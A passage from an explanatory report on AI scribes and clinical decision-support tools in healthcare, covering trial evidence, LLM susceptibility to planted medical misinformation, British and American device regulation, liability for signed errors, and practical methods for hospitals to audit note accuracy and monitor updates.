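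The physicians did rate the notes of clinicians with the tool as better. For example, the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high. They also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these visits and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72%. The trial added no incentives to follow the warnings, so its results are probably what a hospital would get if it introduced such a tool without further encouraging clinicians to use it.

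The model cost about four US cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and supporting the tool. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient in the tool group. Among patients with a fever, there was no clear difference between the groups in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly.

Advice from models appears to help far more in tests on written cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who could consult a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. A written case already contains the relevant findings, whereas in a clinic the model has only what the clinician thought to ask and took the time to type. Three of the 12 safety reports in Korom and colleagues' study concerned visits in which the tool could not have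 helped, because the necessary details never reached the record or the patient left early.

Few studies have measured how advice from AI tools affects patients. The systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* includes 11 studies of such tools in use, and only five of them reported effects on patients.

### How a wrong note misleads the next model

Once a clinician signs a note, other software may use it as a source. A study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, tested how readily models accept false medical claims. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, an article on a health management site, they gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts. Some contained real discharge notes into which physicians had inserted one false recommendation. Others contained invented clinical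 cases or health myths from social media. The task was to identify whether the text contained anything medically wrong.

The models accepted the false recommendation in nearly half of the plain prompts with discharge notes, but far less often in those with social media posts. Particle.news' *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically* puts the figures at about 46% and 9%. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the lead researchers' institution, gives the example of a note advising patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Several models treated this as ordinary guidance. (The press release mentions nine models and over a million prompts, perhaps because it covers only part of the test.)

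The two sets contained different claims, although Particle.news describes them as the same misinformation in two styles. The models' training data probably included the myth about rectal garlic many times, along with its refutation, whereas nobody had written about the advice the physicians invented. The gap therefore reflects the content as well as the clinical style. In a separate result, the models accepted more false claims in discharge notes when the prompt appealed to an authority, which suggests that status does matter.

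Omar and colleagues asked the models to look for errors. A drafting tool is normally meant to reproduce the record faithfully, so it may be less likely to flag them. Suppose an AI scribe mishears a patient and records an aspirin allergy, and the doctor signs the note. At the patient's next hospital stay, a second tool accurately copies the allergy into the discharge summary. A year later he has a heart attack, and a tool that gives advice warns against aspirin because of the recorded allergy.

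Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. This matters for hospitals that choose a small model to keep patients' data on their own computers. But even a much better model could not recognise the false aspirin allergy. It could know that cold milk doesn't treat bleeding, but many people are allergic to aspirin, and only the patient knows that he isn't.

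### The British line: what the maker claims

In Great Britain, software is legally a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The maker's instructions, labels and advertising determine that purpose. The MHRA applies this test to scribes in its guidance of 29 July 2026, and five of the guidance's nine examples show the difference between a scribe that is a device and one that is not.

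| Example | What the product does | What the maker says about it | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | It helps with paperwork | No |
| 5 | Drafts a discharge summary or letter from the record and conversations | It helps with paperwork | No |
| 6 | Summarises a consultation and adds suggested diagnoses or treatments on request | It only summarises, but the sales material promotes "insight generation" | Yes |
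| 7 | Exactly what the product in example 2 does | It "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes" | Yes |
| 8 | Saves transcripts without review, decides which follow-up tests are necessary and orders them | It acts without a clinician's input | Yes |

The products in examples 2 and 7 do the same thing and differ only in their advertising. Devices in Class I, the lowest class, do not need certification by an outside body, but those in Class IIa and above do. A device that allows "direct diagnosis" belongs at least in Class IIa, and the MHRA considers a claim that software supports clinicians in diagnostic tasks enough to place it there. Because of its slogan, the product in example 7 might therefore need outside certification when it would otherwise not be regulated as a device.

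There is a good argument for judging products by their makers' claims. A doctor who has read that a summary guides diagnosis will rely on it more than one who bought it to save typing. Claims are also public before anyone uses the product, when its eventual uses are still unknown. But a maker can avoid regulation by promising less, even if customers use the product exactly as before. The MHRA tries to limit this. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not help a maker whose sales presentation implies the opposite, and makers have to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the design.

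If a draft adds a peptic ulcer that the doctor never mentioned, this is an error in a product like example 2 but intended in one like example 6. The MHRA says that unintended output of this kind does not in itself give a product a medical purpose, though it expects makers to design their products to avoid it. The doctor reads the same words in both cases and may well be influenced by them in the same way.

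### Objections and a safety investigation

The new guidance relaxed the health service's earlier position. From April 2025, suppliers had to treat summarising scribes as medical devices, and they needed Class I registration to join the NHS list of self-certified suppliers, according to the Royal College of Physicians. The change removed a set of legal duties that device makers owe to the regulator. There was no independent test of accuracy to remove, because makers of Class I devices assess their own products.

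The MHRA's main reason is that software does not become a medical device just because clinicians use it. A summary of a meeting between specialists may help them make a decision, but its purpose is still to document the meeting. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospitals co-signed by the MHRA's chief executive, adds a policy reason. A national commission on AI regulation had recommended clear rules in proportion to risk, and the government wants the NHS to become the most AI-enabled health system in the world.

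The Royal College of Physicians objects that scribe software does more than transcribe, because it selects what is important enough to include, and that choice can influence a diagnosis. The man with chest pain is an example, since his one-line summary could mention either his anxiety or his coronary stents. But the same objection applies to a colleague's letter or a template with fixed headings, which also select what the next doctor reads. The stronger objection is that software makes these selections in thousands of consultations, so one fault can affect many patients before anyone notices a pattern.

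The college also fears that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors, and that a serious incident could lead to much harsher rules later. It is less convincing when it claims that the decision will leave the NHS with tools that can't work together, because the letter tells hospitals to buy products that connect to their record systems whatever their legal status. BMJ's *AI scribes* reports similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who say the ruling relies on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess. Experts also worry that scribes compress sound before transcribing it, discarding whatever the software treats as nonessential. A doctor reviewing the draft can't check for words lost this way.

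On 6 August 2026, eight days after the guidance appeared, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, an independent body that investigates risks to patients in England, opened an investigation into AI scribes in NHS hospitals. According to *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026), a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, the investigators gave three reasons: adoption is speeding up while the safety effects remain unclear, hospitals have paid more attention to efficiency than to risk, and the routes for reporting AI incidents are immature. Because of this last problem, the small number of known incidents may reflect either few errors or poor reporting.

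The investigators will look at how scribes have harmed or could harm patients and who is accountable for safety. They expect to publish in summer 2027. They are focusing on hospital care for adults with acute illness, not on children's care or general practice, where many British doctors use scribes.

### The American line: whether a clinician can check the advice

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued in January, interprets the exclusion. Software has to meet four criteria:

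1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as notes, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or gives the professional recommendations about them, without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

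In Britain, an AI scribe that suggests treatments to a clinician is regulated as a medical device, but in the United States, software that offers a ranked list of treatments is not considered one if the clinician can see and judge the reasons for its suggestions.

The FDA lists discharge papers among the kinds of output that can qualify. Its example is software that gathers possible care instructions, medicines and follow-up steps to help a professional prepare the papers after an operation. The software still has to meet the fourth criterion, so a tool that suggests a follow-up scan should show which finding in the record prompted the suggestion.

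The FDA treats drafted radiology summaries differently. Many radiology reports end with an "impression", the radiologist's conclusion. The FDA describes software that drafts the impression from the radiologist's written findings, including a specific diagnosis based on guidelines, for a professional to revise and finalise. Software that offers a single diagnosis does not meet the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It does enforce those rules if the software also analyses the scan itself.

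This tolerance is new. The FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a note by the law firm Cooley. The change suits language models, which tend to write one fluent conclusion, but a busy reader who sees only one answer has less reason to consider others.

The FDA does not extend the exclusion to urgent decisions. Software that detects a possible stroke or sepsis and alerts a doctor is a device, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the alert. The FDA bases this position partly on automation bias, and Cooley criticises the agency for citing only one article on it, a 2004 aviation paper. Medical studies, including those with planted errors, now provide direct evidence of this bias, though the doctors in the planted-error studies were answering messages, not treating emergencies.

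The exclusion does not apply to software aimed at patients because its third criterion covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives patients or their carers recommendations about their care is a device, though under other policies the FDA does not enforce the rules for some low-risk products. This matters for plain-language radiology reports because, although a faithful translation adds no recommendation, Paschali and colleagues found that models can add follow-up advice the radiologist did not give. Patients, unlike doctors, can rarely judge whether such advice has a sound basis.

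The table compares the two countries' approaches.

| What the software does | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts discharge papers for a clinician | Not a device | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Suggests treatments to a clinician | Device | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Drafts a report with a suggested diagnosis, without analysing images | Device | Device rules not enforced under certain conditions |
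| Suggests a diagnosis or treatment to a patient | Device | Device, though enforcement varies |

Under these rules, AI Consult would be a device in Britain because it recommends treatments. In the United States, its status would probably depend on the fourth criterion. The tool gives a reason for each alert, but the FDA also recommends a plain description of how the developer built and tested the software and on what data. That description is difficult to provide for a clinic that uses another company's general-purpose model. In Kenya, the regulator decided that the tool fell outside its remit. The MHRA says European Union device rules apply in Northern Ireland. Those rules classify software differently, so a British supplier may have to follow two sets of rules within the United Kingdom.

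### Who answers for a signed error

The clinician who signs a draft is usually the first to answer for a mistake in it, and the letter from NHS England leaves the duty to review with the clinician. The hospital must also train staff, keep track of incidents and check whether an update has added a function that changes the product's legal status. NHS England wants contracts to give hospitals the right to audit a supplier and to deal with problems when the supplier changes the underlying AI model.

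The supplier's responsibility for an error depends largely on the contract and on whether the product is a medical device. A device maker has duties to the regulator that continue after the sale. If the scribe is not a device, a hospital that wants the supplier to share the cost of an error needs to agree this with the supplier beforehand. Bird & Bird expects that the safety investigation may affect how suppliers and hospitals divide responsibility.

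A doctor who receives advice may have to answer for following a bad suggestion or for ignoring a good one, whereas the main risk with a summary is signing something false. AI Consult makes clinicians acknowledge each red warning, which can help show later that they saw the problem. But a doctor who accepts every suggestion to protect herself would also accept the harmful ones.

Both regulators' exclusions assume that a clinician reviews the output. In all the MHRA's examples of scribes that are not devices, a clinician checks the result, and the FDA requires that a professional be able to judge the basis for a recommendation. But these conditions concern the maker's intended use, so a scribe keeps the same status even if its users sign every draft unread. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need usability tests to show that professionals can review the reasons for a recommendation.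 Neither regulator requires makers of excluded products to measure how many errors clinicians catch, so a hospital that wants to know has to measure it itself.

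## Testing a tool before and after a hospital adopts it

Hospitals have few good tests to copy. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies of ambient scribes published between 2023 and 2026. Most were small pilots or observational studies, and only four were randomised trials. Clinicians were consistently satisfied, but few studies formally audited the notes. Those that did found substantial error rates, with omissions a recurring problem. Studies seldom reported room noise or microphone placement, and almost none tracked errors or graded harm in routine use. Because so few notes were audited, most of the hospitals don't know whether theirs are accurate.

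The reviewers propose a checklist, REDI-ADS, with nine domains in two tiers. The first tier calls for laboratory and technical tests and an explicit list of error types before a hospital uses a scribe. The second covers safe use in daily work, clear patient consent and long-term monitoring. A hospital that follows the checklist still has to decide how many notes to read and what result would make it stop using the scribe.

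### Naming the task and its serious errors

The errors that change care depend on the task. In a visit note, they include a wrong drug or dose, a wrong or missing allergy, and a missing diagnosis. In a discharge summary, an error about a medicine the hospital stopped is among the most important. In a plain-language radiology report, leaving out "cannot exclude" is one such error. Medicines need particular attention in visit notes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*, found that notes were fluent and clear but weaker on factual accuracy and capturing new medications.

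A short list of errors is quick to apply, and reviewers are more likely to agree on it, but it can miss errors nobody expected. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, two scribes recorded a withdrawn treatment as given, an error that fitted no published category. A hospital could use a list of about eight named errors and add a category for "anything else that could harm the patient".

It should also settle borderline cases before anyone reads a note. In another consultation, the doctor allowed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. One reviewer might call any wrong dose serious, while another might say the patient will only get less pain relief. Either rule can work if reviewers apply the same one to every product and to the clinicians' own notes, because the choice of rule can change an error rate several-fold.

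### Putting the same consultations through each product

Before Ontario recommended 20 AI scribes to its doctors in 2024, officials tested them on simulated consultations. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed important details about patients' mental health. Ontario's auditor general reported in May 2026 that note accuracy had carried relatively little weight in the selection (CP24, 2026). She wants the province to give accuracy more weight in future purchases and to set a minimum pass mark (HR Reporter, in *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). The results are a poor guide to today's scribes, but a hospital that tests without a pass mark could still approve an inaccurate tool.

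The hospital has to choose where the test consultations come from.

| Source | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections | Free, no new patient data, comparable with published audits | Suppliers may have tuned their products on them |
| Acted consultations | Reviewers know every fact, and the hospital can add difficult details | Actors are easier to follow than patients |
| Recordings of real visits | Local accents, noise and interruptions | Privacy rules apply, and someone has to establish what people said |

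Acted consultations with local staff are probably the best place to start, with some public ones for comparison. Twenty different conversations are more useful than five conversations recorded four times. In Fox and colleagues' audit, all 18 findings of a disease attributed to the wrong relative came from one consultation and one scribe. A test that included that consultation would make the scribe look very poor at recording family history.

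Testers should give every product the same audio, recorded through the same kind of microphone. The results then come in pairs, which makes a small test more informative. Suppose products A and B each write notes for 100 consultations. Both make a serious error in 5, only A does in 12, only B does in 3, and neither does in 80. Only the 15 consultations where the products differ help show which is better. If the products were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time, the same as with 15 tosses of a fair coin.

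### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, the scribe records real visits and drafts notes that the treating clinicians never see, while they continue to write their own. A hospital could skip this stage and let volunteers edit drafts from the first day, which would cost less and save some of them time immediately.

During the silent run, nobody's care depends on an untested draft, and the hospital gets two independent notes of each visit, one from the scribe and one from the doctor. Reviewers can check both against the recording using the same list of errors. Few published studies offer that comparison, and the hospital can't easily make it later, because once doctors start from drafts, their notes are no longer independent. If 3% of drafts have a serious error, the case for buying the tool is much weaker when the doctors' own rate is 0.5% than when it is also 3%.

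Clinicians in England may use a scribe for a patient's own care without asking for explicit consent, but they have to tell the patient at the start and respect a refusal, according to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. A draft that nobody will use is arguably not part of the patient's care, so a hospital should ask its data protection staff before a silent run. NHS England also suggests telling patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes. A hospital may keep recordings longer to monitor safety and accuracy, but it then has to change what it tells patients.

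### How many notes to read

If reviewers compare 300 notes with the recordings and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. For a hospital that signs 50,000 notes a year, that would mean up to about 500 notes with a serious error. The table shows how much a larger audit could lower this upper limit and how long it would take at ten minutes per note.

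| Notes read, no serious error found | Highest plausible rate | Notes affected per year, at most | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 500 hours |

Reading 1,000 notes instead of 300 takes 117 more hours and lowers the limit by 350 notes a year. Reading 3,000 instead of 1,000 takes another 333 hours and lowers it by only 100. A hospital might therefore read 300 notes before adoption and reach 1,000 during the first year.

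These are upper limits, and the real number may be far smaller. A 300-note audit is good at detecting a bad tool. If 2% of notes had a serious error, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 400. The audit can't distinguish a good tool from an excellent one, because with a true rate of one in 1,000, about three audits in four would find no serious errors. If the reviewers find one serious error in 300 notes, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 notes a year.

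The notes used to estimate an error rate have to be a random sample. An automated checker can pick out suspicious notes for extra reading, but it misses most omissions, and the notes it picks can't be used for the estimate.

### Keeping every unedited draft

Once clinicians start editing drafts, the hospital needs the recording, the unedited draft and the signed note for each audited visit. Comparing both texts with the recording shows whether the tool or the clinician introduced an error.

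| Draft | Signed note | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The clinician caught the error |
| Wrong | Wrong | The clinician missed it |
| Right | Wrong | The clinician introduced it |

A hospital that keeps only signed notes can't tell apart the cases in the last two rows, so it won't know whether to complain to the supplier or train its staff. A signed note may also contain true facts that are missing from the recording, so reviewers should ask the doctor about these before calling them errors.

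A hospital has reasons to keep fewer recordings, transcripts and drafts. British patients have a right to copies of any it still holds, and some lawyers will dislike storing text that the clinician corrected. But the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group, recommends keeping evidence of the clinician's review and of the model version and settings for each visit, partly so that a hospital can investigate an incident or defend itself in court. Drafts take up little space, so a hospital can keep them all. Audio is more sensitive, and the software could keep it for one visit in 50, chosen at random, which would give a hospital with 50,000 visits a year 1,000 recordings to audit.

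### Satisfaction scores and edit counts

Suppliers can easily provide two other measures, clinicians' satisfaction and how much of each draft they change, but neither measures safety. A satisfaction score can only reflect the errors that clinicians noticed. In Biro and colleagues' study, most of the physicians trusted the drafts after missing errors in them.

An edit count treats all words alike. Changing "10 mg" to "5 mg" alters one word in a 200-word note, or 0.5%, but may prevent an overdose. If a doctor rewrites half the note in her own style but leaves the wrong dose, the edit count is 50%. A low count can mean either that the draft was good or that nobody read it.

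Time saved has a similar problem. If one doctor checks each draft for a minute and another signs after five seconds, the dashboard will show more time saved and fewer edits for the second doctor, who may well be happier with the tool. If edits fall over the first six months, the hospital should audit a new sample of signed notes before treating the drop as an improvement. CHAI recommends reporting satisfaction and time savings, but separately from accuracy and safety. Hospitals need both kinds of measure, since clinicians will abandon an accurate tool that wastes their time.

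### Separate results for harder visits

A tool can work well on average but badly for one group of patients. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Victoria Ekstrom of Singapore General Hospital examined six published evaluations of scribes in real use, and none reported results by language and demographic group. In a review described by Medical Economics, University of Edinburgh researchers warn that tools that ignore differences between specialties can disrupt work and worsen inequities if hospitals do not test them locally. They mention settings where the software can't observe an examination, which is true of nearly all telephone visits.

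A random sample of 300 notes includes too few of the less common kinds of visit to measure their error rates well. If 4% of visits involve an interpreter, the sample will have about 12 of them, and even if none of those notes has a serious error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. The hospital should therefore add extra notes, perhaps 100 each from telephone visits, interpreted visits, patients with strong accents or speech difficulties, and children.

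Auditing extra notes from interpreted visits distorts the overall error rate unless the hospital weights the results. Suppose 4% of visits are interpreted, and serious errors affect 8% of those visits and 1% of others. The true overall rate is 0.04 × 8% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 1.3%. If half the audited notes came from interpreted visits, the unweighted rate would be 4.5%.

Ekstrom suggests checking each group's errors in the order they arise. Reviewers first count wrong words in the transcript, then statements attributed to the wrong speaker, then omissions from the note. If the transcripts of children's visits are good but the notes are poor, a better microphone won't improve the notes.

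For transcripts, CHAI suggests action if the word error rate, roughly the share of words the software gets wrong, differs between key groups by more than 10 percentage points. In the 2020 test of speech recognition described earlier, the gap between Black and White speakers was 16 points. But the rule is lenient when error rates are low. A product with 8% errors for one group and 2% for another would pass, although the first group's error rate is four times as high. Checking the ratio between the groups' error rates as well would be safer.

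Until the scribe works well enough for a group of patients, the hospital can switch it off for their visits. Clinicians then have to keep typing, so patients who already struggle to be understood get less eye contact.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A hospital should put its threshold for stopping in writing before the first audit, because people who have bought a tool, trained staff and announced a launch will find reasons to tolerate a bad result. CHAI's figures help only a little in setting that threshold. Before launch, CHAI wants drafts to have well under 3.0 errors per case with the potential for moderate or severe harm, a figure taken from Anderson and colleagues' simulated visits. A product with one such error in every visit could pass. CHAI also compares the share of notes that contain a significant error with a reference figure of 26.3%, but that figure is the average share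 of key facts that were missing or wrong. CHAI does say that its benchmarks are reference points and that hospitals should set their own.

A hospital could stop using the tool after any serious error in a signed note, or only after several. The table gives the chance that an audit of 300 signed notes would lead the hospital to stop.

| True rate of serious errors | Stop after one | Stop after three |
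|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 59% | 6% |
| 1% | 95% | 58% |
| 2% | over 99% | 94% |

The strict rule would often switch off a tool that averages one serious error in 333 notes, which might be a lower rate than the doctors' own. The looser rule would let a tool with a 1% rate continue in about four audits out of ten. A sensible compromise is to investigate every serious error immediately, as CHAI recommends, and to stop using the tool after three in 300 notes or a second error of the same kind. If the silent run showed serious errors in 1% of doctors' own notes, the hospital may prefer to base its threshold on that rate.

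Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off that day. Clinicians have to be able to write notes without it, which may get harder the longer they use it.

### Testing again after each update

A supplier can replace the model behind a scribe without changing anything that users see. None of the three products in Fox and colleagues' audit gave them a version number, so they could report only the dates of their notes, some from June 2026 and most from August. A hospital that audits a product without a version number can't say which version it tested.

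The cheapest way to catch harmful changes from updates is to keep a fixed set of, say, 100 consultations with recordings, known facts and reviewed notes from the day of adoption. The hospital runs the set again after each announced update, and every month or two in case of unannounced ones. Because a model may write a different note from the same recording each time, the hospital should run the set several times at the start to measure how much the results vary without an update. It should also keep part of the set secret from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the product to those cases.

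Rerunning the test set can catch new faults, such as an update that improves the average score but starts adding examinations to notes from telephone visits. It can't show how clinicians respond to the new drafts, so a large update also calls for a new audit of signed notes.

Much of this testing depends on the contract. The hospital needs advance notice of updates, access to the new version before staff use it, and ideally the right to stay on the old one for a few weeks. It should also refuse any clause that forbids it to share test results with other hospitals.

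### What NHS England asks of hospitals and users

NHS England covers much of this ground in its July 2026 guidance on adopting scribes, but leaves many of the details to each organisation.

| Step | What NHS England asks |
|---|---|
| Name the serious errors | Appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log, a list of what could go wrong and how to prevent it |
| Compare products | Ask the supplier for evidence of its error rates and for its safety case |
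| Try the tool out | Limit pilots to four months, with all the usual rules in force |
| Audit notes | Audit regularly, using data collected and analysed independently of the manufacturer |
| Check groups of patients | Confirm that the tool works for different accents, and watch for patients who avoid care because of it |
| Respond to errors | Report and review incidents |
| Check updates | Review changes in function, and secure contract rights that apply when the model changes |

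It sets no number of notes to audit and no error rate at which to stop, and it does not call for a silent run or a local comparison of products. National rules may reasonably avoid setting one error threshold for both a dermatology clinic and an emergency department. But this wording would let a hospital report "no serious errors" after auditing only 20 notes.

A hospital can carry out a serious audit in four months. Reading 1,000 notes in that time takes about ten hours a week, which several reviewers could share. For the national registry, NHS England checks only whether a supplier's submission is complete and does not endorse the products, so a hospital should not treat a listing as a substitute for an audit.

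NHS England wrote to hospitals in the same month, asking boards to make sure that arrangements like those in the table exist. Users have to check each output soon enough to review it meaningfully. If the scribe has translated the conversation, someone who understands the language may need to check the translation too.

NHS England relies heavily on these checks but does not ask hospitals to measure how many errors their clinicians catch. The Ontario auditor general proposed that software make users confirm they have reviewed each note, but that would not measure caught errors either. The confirmation records who is responsible, and a tired doctor can tick the box without reading the note. Hospitals can measure what clinicians catch by comparing the drafts with the signed notes.

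### What a small clinic can do

A clinic with five doctors and no analyst can't compare products or run a silent trial, but it can use other people's tests. It can ask the supplier for its error rate, what counted as an error, who counted them and whether the tested version is still in use. In England, a practice can also ask its integrated care board, the regional NHS body, for help with the safety paperwork.

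The clinic can then run a small audit as part of its routine work. If each of its five doctors checks two of a colleague's notes a week against the transcript or recording, they will check about 500 notes in 50 working weeks. Colleagues are better checkers than the author, who tends to read what she meant to write. The clinic has to choose the notes at random, for instance by drawing appointment numbers, so that nobody picks the easy ones. If the doctors find no serious errors in 500 notes, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. Clinics that use the same product and the same list of errors can pool their results, and ten such clinics could check 1,000 notes in about two and a half months.

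Testing an update takes less work. Two staff members can act out three short consultations: a phone call, a visit in which the patient mentions an allergy in passing, and one in which the doctor prescribes a medicine and then changes her mind. This takes about half an hour, and anyone present can spot the mistakes. This test would not detect a rare error, but it could show that an update has broken something basic.

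Patients can also help check the draft if the doctor reads the medicines, allergies and next steps aloud before they leave. This takes perhaps 30 seconds, and the patient is the only other person who knows what was said. If the interpreter is still there, the patient can repeat the instructions back, which could expose a wrong dose that would not be apparent from the recording or the note.
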